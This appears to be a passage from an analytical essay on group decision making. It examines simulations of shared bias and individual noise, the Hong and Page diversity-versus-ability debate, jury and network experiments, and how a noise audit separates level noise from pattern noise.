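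Sayama and Dionne describe the noise as white, meaning that a member's error on one idea is independent of their error on any other. A member may overrate a phone with a torch and underrate an otherwise identical phone without one. Real misjudgements are usually more consistent across similar ideas. An accountant who thinks buyers will refuse anything but the cheapest model would underrate all expensive phones. Dionne and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their members differ in utility functions but not in areas of expertise.

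Neither paper names the probability distribution. The calculations below assume that every value in the interval is equally likely and that β is zero, so U is the true value.

### Lower convergence and lower quality

In the 2007 paper, which Farrell reprints, quality dropped from close to 1 in groups with neither error to just above 0.5 in the noisiest groups. In the five-member groups of the 2019 model, it fell from roughly 0.8 without noise to about 0.5 when ν was near 1. Groups in the 2019 model probably do worse without noise because their members pick at random which ideas to change or combine, whereas members in the older model usually work on the best of five ideas.

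Convergence in the 2019 groups fell from roughly 0.5 to roughly 0.4. The scale is logarithmic, so this drop is larger than it looks. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 32 equally popular ideas, and a score of 0.4 to 64. Each group starts with 25 ideas, usually all different, which gives a convergence of about 0.54. Even groups without noise finish about as divided as they began, because half of their moves invent new ideas, and noisy groups finish more divided.

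Members who value the same option differently undo one another's work. Suppose a phone is worth 0.55, and ν is 0.2. If the engineer values it at 0.75 and the accountant at 0.35, the engineer will tend to add copies of it and the accountant will tend to delete them. In a group without noise, both would value it at 0.55 and treat it the same way.

### Why private errors do not cancel

Take two phones that are truly worth 0.8 and 0.6, again with ν = 0.2. A member values the better phone at something between 0.6 and 1 and the worse one at something between 0.4 and 0.8. The member can get them the wrong way round only if both values land between 0.6 and 0.8. Each does so half the time, and the wrong order is then as likely as the right one, so the probability of a mistake is

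½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

If five members voted on the pair, the majority would be wrong 1.6 percent of the time. If they instead averaged their values for each phone, they would be wrong about 0.25 percent of the time.

Members of the simulated group never report their values to one another or vote. A member who draws both phones while looking for something to advocate adds a copy of the one it prefers, and a mistaken copy counts as much as a correct one. Since discussion doesn't change anyone's values, a member who ranks the two phones wrongly will do so in all 60 rounds.

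Some errors cancel. If four of the five members prefer the better phone, it will probably gain copies faster than the worse one, so the pool works a little like a running poll. It is a poor poll because members look at only five ideas at a time, popular ideas turn up more often, and an idea that one member overrates early can gain a lead before members who dislike it happen to draw it.

Choosing among several ideas also makes the errors worse. A member who uses the improvement move compares five changed copies and adds the one it values most. Suppose all five are truly worth 0.5. With ν = 0.2, the member's values for them are scattered between 0.3 and 0.7, and the highest averages 0.63. The member therefore proposes what looks like an improvement of 0.13, but the group gains nothing. The member's value for any one copy is correct on average, but the copy it values most is usually one it overrates.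 The error grows with the number of copies compared, and the highest of twenty would average 0.68.

White noise also breaks up the smooth landscape that lets members improve an idea step by step. In the rough picture of a typical problem used earlier, an idea four choices away from the best one is worth about 0.53, and an idea three choices away is worth about 0.58. With ν = 0.2, a member comparing the two prefers the worse one 38 percent of the time. Ideas closer to the best one are easier to compare because their values differ more. A member comparing an idea two choices away (0.67) with an idea one choice away (0.85) prefers the worse one about 17 percent of the time.

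At ν = 1, each member's values are completely random. An idea is a peak for a member if that member values it above all ten ideas that differ from it in a single answer. With random values, this happens with probability 1/11, so each member sees about 93 peaks among the 1,024 ideas, in different places from everyone else's. The true landscape has only a handful, around the better reference ideas. The 2007 paper had already argued that when members see a problem differently, the landscape becomes more complex and the group is more likely to get stuck on a lesser peak.

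### Noise at the ends of the scale

Because values cannot go below 0 or above 1, noise near the ends of the scale pushes them mostly towards the middle. If ν is 0.2, the best idea gets a value between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average. The table shows the average value that an unlimited number of members would give to ideas of different true values.

| True value | ν = 0.2 | ν = 0.4 | ν = 0.6 | ν = 0.8 | ν = 1 |
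|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Up to ν = 0.5, the averages are compressed but keep the ideas in the right order, which is all that choosing an idea requires. Above 0.5, the limits cut off both ends of the interval for middling ideas. Every idea with a true value between 1 − ν and ν then gets a value drawn from the whole range from 0 to 1, so members cannot tell these ideas apart, however many values they average. This band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 at ν = 0.6 and from 0.2 to 0.8 at ν = 0.8. In the rough picture, the band at ν = 0.6 contains all 968 ideas that differ from the best one in three or more choices. Members who start among these ideas cannot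 tell which changes are improvements until they come within two choices of the best idea.

At ν = 1 the band covers the entire scale, so members' values contain no information about the true ones and the group chooses blindly. Since the ten reference values average 0.5, the program's design guarantees a quality of about 0.5 at ν = 1, whatever the members do in the discussion. The simulation was needed only to find out how quickly quality falls to that level as ν rises. Sayama and Dionne also ran groups with ν = 1.2, but any ν of 1 or more gives the same interval, so their two highest levels are the same condition.

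These results assume that the formula gives an interval from which the program draws. If the program instead added a random amount between −ν and ν and moved any result outside the scale to the nearest end, some information would remain even at ν = 1, where members would on average value the best idea at 0.75 and the worst at 0.25. Both papers report a quality of about 0.5, which fits the interval reading better.

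### Conflict or lost information

Both papers link noise to conflict among members. Conflict is a natural explanation for the fall in convergence, since members delete what others have added. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in quality, because noise would also worsen the decisions of someone working alone.

Imagine a single member who can scan all 1,024 ideas and choose its own favourite. The rough picture of a typical problem gives these approximate results:

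| ν | The favourite is truly the best idea | Average true value of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.52 |

For ν = 0.2, the best idea's main competitors are its ten nearest neighbours, each worth about 0.85. The member values the best idea at x, between 0.8 and 1, and each neighbour at something between 0.65 and 1. The probability that all ten neighbours fall below x is

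5 × ∫ [(x − 0.65)/0.35]¹⁰ dx ≈ 0.16

with the integral running from 0.8 to 1. An actual problem also has other peaks, which would make the percentages somewhat lower.

In this rough picture, a random idea is worth 0.52 on average, so at ν = 0.6 the lone member already chooses no better than chance. This member has no one to disagree with. It chooses badly because the values it assigns to ideas are inaccurate, and scanning so many ideas almost guarantees that it will find one it badly overrates.

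A group could do better than its members if they pooled what they know. At ν = 0.2, five members who averaged their values would put the best idea above its ten neighbours a little more than half the time, instead of 16 percent of the time. With enough members, averaging would identify the best idea at any ν below 1, since its average value stays higher than any other idea's. The simulated members have this information between them, but the discussion rules give them no way to combine it directly.

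One further experiment would separate conflict from lost information. The program would generate one noisy utility function and give it to all five members. Each member would be as badly informed as in the original runs, but no two members would disagree. There are three possible results:

- If quality fell as much as it does in groups with separate noise, lost information would be a sufficient explanation.
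- If quality held up much better, disagreement would be causing additional damage.
- If quality fell further, members with separate errors must be correcting one another to some extent, and their disagreements would on balance be improving the decision.

Neither paper reports such a test, which could also help explain why agreement falls. If convergence recovered completely in these groups, disagreement among members would explain the loss. If it recovered only partly, the rough landscape itself must also scatter the group's support, because members who see many peaks have many ideas worth advocating.

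### Equal settings, unequal errors

A noisy function that all members share would count as group-level bias, but it would differ from the bias that β produces. β distorts only the ten reference ideas, so the group's function stays smooth and members can climb it step by step, though they may reach the wrong peak. The program applies ν to every idea separately, which makes the function rough.

The same setting also produces errors of different sizes for β and individual noise. If an idea is equally far from all ten references, β shifts its value by the average of ten random amounts, some positive and some negative, which is typically about a third as large as a single amount (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Individual noise shifts the value by a full amount. The flipped answers and the rescaling change the effect of β somewhat, but they don't make the two scales equivalent.

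Shared bias and individual noise also differ in how often the best idea is ranked first. By the estimates in the section on shared bias, a group with β = 0.2 ranks the best idea first 38 percent of the time, whereas a member with ν = 0.2 does so at most 16 percent of the time. At 0.4 the figures are 16 and 3 percent, and at 1 they are 2 and 0.1 percent, so a ranking still carries some information about quality at β = 1 but none at ν = 1.

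Dionne and colleagues plot β and ν on axes that both run from 0 to 1, but comparing how far quality falls along each axis does not show whether bias or noise is worse. A fair comparison would first choose settings that make a single member equally inaccurate, as in the earlier example of two teams whose members all had an expected squared error of 25. Neither paper does this. The finding that bias leaves convergence unchanged while noise reduces it does not depend on such matching, because it holds across the whole range of β.

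### Larger groups

Adding members should help if private errors cancelled in discussion as they do in an average. Dionne and colleagues ran the 2019 model with groups of 5 to 640 members, at β = 0 and ν = 0.2. As groups grew, quality rose from a little under 0.8 to nearly 0.9, while convergence fell from about 0.45 to about 0.15.

Quality could rise with group size because larger groups search more, rather than because errors cancel. A group of 640 starts with 3,200 random ideas, compared with 25 for the small group. The chance that the best of the 1,024 possible ideas is among them is 96 percent for the large group and 2.4 percent for the small one. The large group also makes 38,400 moves instead of 300. Dionne and colleagues also attribute the gain to search, since members in different parts of a large network can pursue different lines of discussion at the same time. They add that members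 must stay connected so that good ideas can spread and win support.

The experiment used only one level of noise. Repeating the runs without noise would show how much of the improvement comes from search alone. If errors also cancel, adding members should help more when ν is high than when it is zero.

The groups also start at different levels of convergence, which affects how to interpret the fall. The small group's 25 starting ideas have a convergence of 0.54, and the group ends slightly below that. The large group's 3,200 starting ideas cover almost the whole range of possibilities, so its convergence starts at only about 0.03. By this measure, the large group moves towards agreement during the discussion, but still ends with much less agreement than the small group.

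Larger groups were also more sparsely linked. Members had an average of four links each, so in a group of 640 they heard from fewer than one colleague in a hundred. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of sparse links, which may themselves improve decisions. *A Social Interpolation model of group problem-solving* (Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez, 2021) describes earlier research with people in which the advantage of less connected groups over more connected ones grew as problems required more exploration. Running a fully connected group of 640, or changing the number of links in a group of fixed size, would separate the two effects.

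The experiment did vary the pattern of links, using three kinds of network:

- In a random network, the program links randomly chosen pairs of members.
- In a small-world network, members sit in a circle and have links to their two nearest neighbours on each side. The program then redirects a tenth of the links to random members, which creates a few shortcuts across the circle.
- In a scale-free network, a few members have very many links and most have few. The program builds it by adding members one at a time, each with a preference for linking to people who already have many links.

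The network pattern made no substantial difference to convergence. With 640 members, most groups found the best idea in all three kinds of network, but those in small-world networks did so most often. Over 500 runs of each kind, this advantage was statistically significant, while random and scale-free networks did not differ significantly from each other. *Effects of Social Network Size and Topology on Evolutionary Decision Making* explains that members of a small-world network talk mostly within local clusters, which can work on different ideas for longer. In the other networks, links run everywhere, which spreads information efficiently but mixes the discussions too early. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the final outcomes, not whether clusters pursued different ideas.

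In the model with ν, a member's understanding of the problem never changes. A later model comes closer to letting members combine what they know. In *Group Size and Group Performance in Small Collaborative Team Settings* (2022), Cao, MacLaren and colleagues, including Sayama, Dionne and Yammarino, simulated small teams whose members search for solutions, respond to one another's proposals, and use those proposals to update their own understanding.

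When members shared information ineffectively, larger teams did worse than smaller ones early in the discussion, however complex the problem was. In the long run, larger teams did as well as smaller ones on simple problems and better on moderately complex ones, because they had developed a greater variety of solutions. On highly complex problems, this variety led to more disagreement, which hindered larger teams.

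Effective information sharing significantly improved teams of every size, and larger teams improved most. This may be because sharing lets members correct their private errors, and larger teams have more separate judgements to combine. It may also be because good proposals reach more people in larger teams.

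## When differences between members help

According to the diversity identity, disagreement makes a group's average more accurate, provided that its members are no less accurate individually. In the Binghamton simulations, disagreement makes the group's decision worse. These results are compatible because raising ν in the simulations makes every member less accurate, while the usual case for diversity compares groups whose members are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

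### Different mistakes and larger mistakes

Suppose five people each forecast a phone's sales with an expected squared error of 1. Part of this error is common to all five, and the rest is independent from person to person. Averaging the forecasts leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the independent part by five. If the shared fraction is 0.8, perhaps because everyone read the same survey, the average has an expected squared error of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. If they used different sources and the shared fraction is only 0.2, the error is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36. The group's error is less than half as large in the second case, even though each member's forecast is no more accurate.

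A third team has the same shared error as the second but four times as much private error. In the table, disagreement is the expected variance of the five forecasts around their own average.

| Team | Shared error | Private error | One member's error | Disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Different sources | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
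| Different sources, careless members | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.56 | 0.84 |

Disagreement increases with each row, but the average improves and then gets worse. It improves from the first team to the second because private error replaces shared error. It gets worse with the third team, which only adds private error, as happens when a programmer raises ν and leaves β unchanged. Extra noise on top of the same bias therefore does harm in both averaging and simulated discussion.

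When five people average their forecasts, removing one unit of shared error makes up for five extra units of private error. The first and third teams tie because the third has 0.6 less shared error and 3.0 more private error. When N people average, the rate is N to one, but it falls to one to one if the group adopts one member's forecast, because no private error cancels. The members of the simulated group never pool their values, so no formula gives the rate for their discussions.

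### Choosing members

Recruitment can change both errors. Dionne and colleagues argue that people with similar backgrounds, expertise and opinions will have less conflict but run a greater risk of a shared bias. People with different backgrounds may have more conflict, but together they may form a more accurate picture of the problem. In the model, a diverse group has a lower β and a higher ν. Dionne and colleagues therefore recommend similar members for time-critical missions, where the team must agree quickly, and different members when the quality of the solution matters most.

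Their simulation does not test this trade-off, because it sets β and ν separately, so a rise in one error does not make the other fall. The link between them comes from research on real teams, which Dionne and colleagues call mixed. They cite a study by Nijstad and Kaps in which groups whose members had the same preferences failed to share information that only one member had. They also cite a meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart in which every kind of conflict, including conflict about the task, was associated with worse performance.

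The simulation could still help a manager who knew how much a change of members would alter β and ν. Suppose that replacing the phone team's designer with someone from the new market would lower β from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise ν from 0.1 to 0.3. The manager could compare the average decision quality at the two settings and choose the better one. But neither Binghamton paper estimates how much a real recruit would change either number.

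Giving each background its own distorted set of reference ideas would be a small change to the program and would test the trade-off directly. Five members with the same background would share one distortion, as they do now, while five members with different backgrounds would each have a different distortion of the same size. Individual members would be equally inaccurate in both groups, so any difference in decision quality would come from the group's composition.

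### Similar and mixed groups name a phone

Simulations had suggested that groups do better when their members understand a problem in the same way, and Sayama and Dionne tested this with people. In their experiment, 50 students in 13 groups thought up an American name for an Asian cell phone. Some groups took part in 2008 and the rest in 2011.

A computer program formed the groups so that half had members of the same gender, major and graduation year, and half had members who differed on all three as much as possible. The researchers did not tell the students which kind of group they were in. Each group's leader received a list of the phone's features, such as an easy-to-use keypad and a long battery life, and learned that its original name sounded wrong to English speakers. Each group handed in its chosen name and a list of all the names it had considered. The class then saw the chosen names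 on a screen, and each student ranked them independently.

The mixed groups considered significantly more names (p = 0.0456). The names they chose also ranked slightly higher, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.2816). Sayama and Dionne had predicted that the similar groups would do better.

The experiment was too small to show much about quality. With six or seven groups in each condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large. The result about the number of names is also fragile, because it would not pass the halved significance threshold of 0.025 that researchers often use when they test two outcomes.

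Sayama and Dionne explain the result on quality as two effects that roughly offset each other. They suggest that conflict made the mixed groups' choices worse, but that these groups also had less shared bias because their members better represented the taste of the whole class. Both effects are plausible, but the researchers proposed this explanation after the results, and it could have fitted any outcome. They could have attributed worse choices by the mixed groups to conflict, and much better ones to reduced bias. They did not measure bias or noise in any group, so the data cannot show that either effect occurred. Dionne and colleagues nevertheless state in the later paper that experiments with people confirmed the earlier model's predictions. This experiment supported only the prediction that similar groups would settle more easily, and only indirectly.

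The experiment also assumes that gender, major and graduation year indicate how a student understands a marketing problem. A management student may well think about product names differently from an engineer, but it is less clear why a third-year student should think differently from a fourth-year one. Most of the project's experiments took place in a single course for third- and fourth-year bioengineering and management students, so even the mixed groups may have had much in common. Students with the same major and year are also more likely to know one another, and friends may settle on a name sooner for reasons unrelated to how they picture the phone.

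Moreover, a group whose members differ as much as possible need not represent the class. According to *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, researchers draw unjustified conclusions when they mix up concepts of diversity. Egalitarian diversity is highest when members are spread evenly over the categories, while representative diversity is highest when the group has the same mix as some larger population. Sayama and Dionne's program aimed at something like egalitarian diversity, but their explanation relies on representative diversity. If four-fifths of a class studied management, a group with two management students and two engineering students would be evenly mixed but would represent the class's taste poorly.

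### Searching differently and judging differently

The best-known argument that diverse groups solve problems better concerns differences in how members look for solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulate problem solvers who differ in this way and report that a team of randomly chosen solvers outperformed a team of the best individual solvers.

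The solvers search a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a value, for the highest value. Each solver has three different step sizes, all whole numbers from 1 to 20. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) describes a solver with the steps 1, 11 and 4. It first looks one position to its right and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 11, 4 and 1 again, always from its current position, and stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. The solvers can work as a relay, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can improve on the group's position.

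There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers, because the order of the steps matters. Hong and Page scored each one by the average value it reached from all 2,000 starting points. They then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random.

The best solvers tend to have similar steps, so a team of them keeps looking in the same places. Abigail Thompson (2014) repeated the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and listed the members of both teams from one run. The ten best solvers used only ten different step sizes, while the random team used nineteen of the twenty available.

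This matters because a relay gets stuck at any position that is higher than all the positions its members can reach from there. On a ring with random values, a position is higher than all c positions they can reach with probability 1/(c + 1). A single solver with three steps can get stuck at about 2,000/4 = 500 positions, the best team in Thompson's run at about 2,000/11 = 182, and the random team at about 2,000/20 = 100.

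In Hong and Page's model, solvers always agree on the value of a position. Hankins and colleagues call this assumption evaluative consensus and consider it more restrictive than the model's others. In the terms of the Binghamton simulations, β and ν are both zero, and only the ways of searching vary. The closest equivalent in Sayama and Dionne's model is their finding that a balanced mix of moves helps.

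A relay works badly when members disagree about what counts as an improvement. Suppose the engineer thinks that adding a radio improves the phone and the accountant thinks that removing it does. The engineer adds the radio, the accountant takes it out, and the relay never stops. Such disagreement can make a group undo its own progress, although differences in how members search widen the range of options it considers. As in the Binghamton simulations, even a wide search cannot correct a bias that all members share.

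The two kinds of difference often occur together. Hankins and colleagues note that people with more diverse perspectives on a problem are also more likely to disagree about what counts as a good solution. A colleague from the new market might suggest designs that nobody else would have thought of and reject designs that everyone else likes.

### Objections to Hong and Page

Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page later named "diversity trumps ability". Thompson argues that it is incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. In her illustration, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Ten thousand throws will produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the fifty best individuals in that pool are all copies of that solver. The mixed team must win because the theorem assumes that all the solvers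 together always find the best solution, that no solver finds it alone from every starting point, and that copies of one solver achieve no more than a single copy.

Employers cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring. Identical people would also not behave like identical solvers. She writes that ten copies of a painting program would all paint the same wall, whereas ten human painters would divide up the house. The model therefore overestimates how much a group loses when its members have the same skills.

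The simulation does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Thompson accepts the simulation's result but attributes it to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the places in which their steps differ. By that measure, Thompson's random team scored 131 out of 135 and the team of the best solvers scored 120. If diversity were the cause, teams with the maximum diversity score should do even better, but they did worse than the median random team.

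That result is clearer evidence against the measure than against variety itself. The measure counts the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because they differ in all three places, though they use the same steps. Ten solvers could score 135 while using only ten different step sizes. Hankins and colleagues report that in this kind of problem, most of the benefit comes from the number of different steps a group can use, not from their order.

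Other critics have asked how general the result is. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the ring model and a related one in which solutions are strings of ones and zeros. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, changed the model so that the best performers were more plausibly experts. The random team then lost its advantage, but changing other settings restored it.

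Defenders of the model make a more modest claim than Page's slogan. According to Hankins and colleagues, random teams tend to be more varied than expert ones when the problem has many peaks, there are many possible ways of searching, and the group is large but not too large. They also let solvers misunderstand one another, in some cases more often when they differed more. Varied teams still tended to do better, but their advantage depended on how complex the problem was and how the team worked together. A way of working that limited the damage from misunderstandings in one setting could increase it in another.

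According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that ability matters more than diversity for difficult technical and mathematical problems, but that diversity matters more for estimating a number. This makes sense because a group can succeed at a "truth wins" task if one member finds the solution, whereas every member's error affects an average, so it matters whether the errors are in the same direction.

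### Jurors who know different things

Members of a group can also differ in what they know. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulate juries of twelve whose members differ only in this way. Each case has 100 reasons, some pointing to guilt and the rest to innocence, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The correct verdict is the one whose reasons have the greater total strength.

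Every juror starts with 15 reasons and leans towards the side on which its reasons add up to more. At each step, a randomly chosen juror states one of its reasons, and the others add it to theirs if it is new. The discussion continues until all twelve agree. Grim and colleagues ran 10,000 cases for each setting.

In the basic version, jurors belong to one of two subgroups, A or B. Half of the reasons for guilt are available only to A jurors, half of the reasons for innocence only to B jurors, and the rest to everyone. An A juror therefore draws from about 50 reasons for guilt and 25 for innocence, and starts on average with ten for guilt and five for innocence, whatever the truth is. B jurors lean equally toward innocence.

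A jury of twelve A jurors has a shared bias that discussion cannot remove, because nobody in the room can mention the reasons that only B jurors know. Replacing half of them with B jurors does not make the average juror more accurate, since guilt and innocence are equally likely, but it makes the two leanings oppose each other. The first two forecasting teams differed in the same way, except that jurors talk to each other and their shared error depends on who is in the group. Juries with six jurors of each kind were the most accurate.

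Grim and colleagues then examined cases in which the defendant was innocent. When the evidence for innocence was strong, juries with only three B jurors did about as well as the best juries in the basic version. Juries needed more B jurors in closer cases. In another version, the subgroups knew different reasons, but neither subgroup's reasons favoured one side. Mixed juries still did slightly better, because their members repeated one another less and raised more of the evidence.

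These jurors all give each reason the same weight, so the model, like Hong and Page's, contains no differences in judgement. If every juror had heard all 100 reasons, the jury would always reach the correct verdict. Real jurors who have heard the same testimony may still disagree about whether a witness is credible, and Grim and colleagues leave such disagreements out of their model. They do not claim that their results have direct implications for policy.

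### Less contact can preserve differences

In a final version, all jurors had access to the same pool of reasons, but they did not always hear what members of the other subgroup said. An evenly divided jury reached the correct verdict in 78.6 percent of cases when jurors heard everything, and in 83.5 percent when each juror had only a 10 percent chance of hearing a given remark from the other subgroup.

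Poor communication helped because it delayed agreement. Jurors who would have changed their minds after one remark kept their view a little longer, so the discussion went on. By the time the jury was unanimous, the average juror knew 45.1 reasons instead of 36.4. With no communication between the subgroups, juries would rarely reach a unanimous verdict.

Grim and colleagues compare this to Kevin Zollman's simulations of gamblers who try two slot machines and share their results with their neighbours. Gamblers arranged in a ring agreed most slowly but settled on the better machine most often. Researchers call such temporary variety transient diversity, and one review supports it in its title, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. However, according to *Group problem solving* (2024), sparse links also slow the spread of good solutions,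 so fewer links help only under certain conditions. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a longstanding debate in which earlier studies disagreed about which networks are best for complex problems.

Cao and colleagues tested contact between members with 617 university students in experiments published in January 2025. The students worked anonymously on a website similar to Twitter for about 15 minutes a day over ten working days. One group of 423 wrote slogans for a mediocre laptop, and the other 194 wrote very short stories. Each student was in a network of 20 to 25 people and could post ideas and comment on or "like" the ideas of those they were linked to. At the end, students submitted their favourite ideas for outside experts to rate.

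The researchers measured functional diversity, meaning differences in knowledge, skills and experience that matter for the task, much more directly than the phone-naming experiment had. Each student wrote about 300 words on their studies, skills and interests, and software turned the text into a list of 400 numbers, so that similar backgrounds had similar lists. In a check on 30 sets of three descriptions, the software's distances correlated with distances judged by two people (p = 0.0084).

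In most of the networks, students sat on a virtual ring and had links to the two nearest people on each side. Each session had three such networks with about the same overall diversity but different seating. In one, neighbours had similar backgrounds, in another they had different backgrounds, and in the third the seating was random. The experiment thus tested how differences should be arranged within a group, not whether a group should have them.

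Students with similar neighbours wrote the most varied slogans, presumably because different parts of the ring developed different kinds of idea. But in all four slogan sessions, the randomly seated network produced the best single slogan, and the network with dissimilar neighbours had the highest average score. Cao and colleagues suggest that dissimilar neighbours weed out weak ideas but also make people cautious, while random seating strikes a balance. In the story task, where students had less reason to interact, the networks did not differ in variety.

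The ratings are suggestive but inconclusive. If the three seating plans were equally good, the chance that one of them would rank first in all four sessions on a given measure would be 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4 percent. But the researchers looked at several measures, and their statistical test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with only four sessions. The difference in variety was statistically significant, but that analysis treated each network's ten days as independent observations, and ideas on consecutive days probably resemble each other.

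Eight further networks of 20 students each were fully connected, so everyone saw every slogan. These students posted about as often as those on the rings, but their slogans were significantly less varied and seemed to score somewhat lower. However, all the fully connected sessions took place in the autumn of 2019, and none of the slogan sessions on the rings did. Cao and colleagues note that some sessions attracted mostly management students and others mostly engineering students, so some of the difference in results may come from who took part.

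In the fully connected networks, the researchers could also compare every pair of members. The more two students' backgrounds differed, the more their slogans differed. This supports the phone-naming experiment's assumption that people with different backgrounds contribute different ideas, though it does not show that they make different errors.

The students could not tell which arrangement worked better. Those in fully connected networks rated their own final slogans more highly and felt they had learned more from the others. *To connect or not to connect (and if so, to whom)?* (2025), the research team's account of the project, explains that seeing more information may give people the illusion of having done well.

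## Telling shared bias from individual noise in a real group

Unlike a programmer who sets β and ν, a manager with a real team doesn't know how large each error is. The manager has only the members' judgements and perhaps, much later, some outcomes.

### What scatter reveals

As before, suppose that each member's forecast is the truth plus a shared error b and a private error: xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ. Subtracting one member's forecast from another's gives

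xᵢ − xⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

The truth θ and the shared error b both cancel when one member's forecast is subtracted from another's. Differences between members therefore measure private error even if nobody knows the right answer, but they contain no information about b. The average forecast depends on b, but only through the sum θ + b. If the phone team's forecasts average 140,000, they fit sales of 140,000 and no bias just as well as sales of 100,000 and a bias of 40,000.

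Scatter measures noise only if members judge separately, because people who see one another's estimates move closer together, as the Zürich students did. A manager who wants to know how noisy a team is should collect written estimates before the meeting.

Comparing whole groups has the same limit. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models how errors pass through panels and other stages of a decision, and notes that two panels agree more when they share a bias. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021). This shows a lot of noise, but the committees' agreement on other papers may reflect the papers' quality or a shared taste.

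A shared taste can make two panels agree more while making both less accurate. Suppose the quality of papers has a variance of 1, and each panel's average score equals quality plus an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The two panels' scores then correlate at 1/1.5 = 0.67, and each panel's scores correlate with quality at 1/√1.5 = 0.82. Now suppose both panels also like fashionable topics, which adds the same error, with a variance of 1, to both scores. The correlation between the panels rises to 2/2.5 = 0.80, while each panel's correlation with quality falls to 1/√2.5 = 0.63.

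### Detecting a shared bias

A group that keeps a record of its judgements can estimate its shared bias by comparing them with outcomes. The phone team could use the average error of its past sales forecasts as an estimate of b. Suppose the error of the team's average forecast varies from phone to phone with a standard deviation of 20,000. After four phones, the estimate of b has a standard error of 20,000/√4 = 10,000, so a bias of 40,000 would be easy to detect. A bias of 10,000 would take about sixteen phones to detect, and a firm may not launch that many in a decade.

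Some outcomes are never observed. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* gives the example of a doctor who judges one treatment more likely to work than another. The patient receives only one treatment, so nobody learns what the other would have done.

An outside benchmark can replace outcomes. Arbuzov suggests giving judges cases with known answers and asking each judge to score the same case more than once. Variation in a judge's scores for the same case is noise, and the remaining gap from the known answer is that judge's bias. The bias that judges share can then be estimated by comparing these gaps across judges. Arbuzov has not yet estimated any of these quantities for a real panel. When the benchmark is itself expert opinion, as in the study of Singapore's combat teams, the experts' shared errors go undetected.

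A manager without outcomes or a benchmark can ask a differently composed group for estimates. Suppose a second team of five has never seen the survey of office workers, and private errors in both teams have a standard deviation of 10,000. From noise alone, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 10,000²/5), or about 6,300. If one team averages 140,000 and the other 95,000, noise is very unlikely to explain the gap, so at least one team is biased, though the comparison doesn't show which. If the averages match, both teams may be right or may share a bias.

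### How a noise audit works

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out a procedure for measuring noise in an organisation in an appendix to their 2021 book *Noise*. It suits organisations in which many people make the same kind of judgement, such as insurers or courts. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the steps:

1. The organisation forms a team with experts in the judgement under study, a project manager and a senior sponsor, and chooses the people whose judgements it will compare.
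2. The experts write realistic cases. If the cases are not credible, nobody will trust the results.
3. The team prepares a questionnaire about the reasons behind the answers, such as which facts in each case mattered most.
4. Before the study starts, the sponsors review the materials, say how much disagreement they expect and would accept, and commit to accepting the results.
5. All participants judge every case at the same time, without contact and with a promise of anonymity. The organisers describe the exercise as a study of decision making, not as a noise audit.
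6. The team measures the disagreement, looks for its sources and proposes changes.

The analysis splits noise into parts. Level noise is the difference between judges who are generally high and judges who are generally low. Pattern noise is what remains when judges react differently to particular cases. Suppose three members of the phone team forecast sales of three hypothetical phones, in thousands:

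| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C | Member's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 120 | 60 | 120 | 100 |
| Accountant | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Sales manager | 90 | 100 | 140 | 110 |
| Average for the phone | 90 | 70 | 110 | 90 |

The forecasts for a phone have an average variance of 644 around their mean. Differences between the members' overall averages account for 72 percent of this, mostly because the accountant always forecasts low. The other 28 percent is pattern noise, such as the engineer's high forecast for phone A and low one for phone B. Some of it may be occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgement from day to day, but the team would have to ask everybody twice to find out.

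If the office-worker survey had added 40 to all nine forecasts, the audit would have produced exactly the same results.

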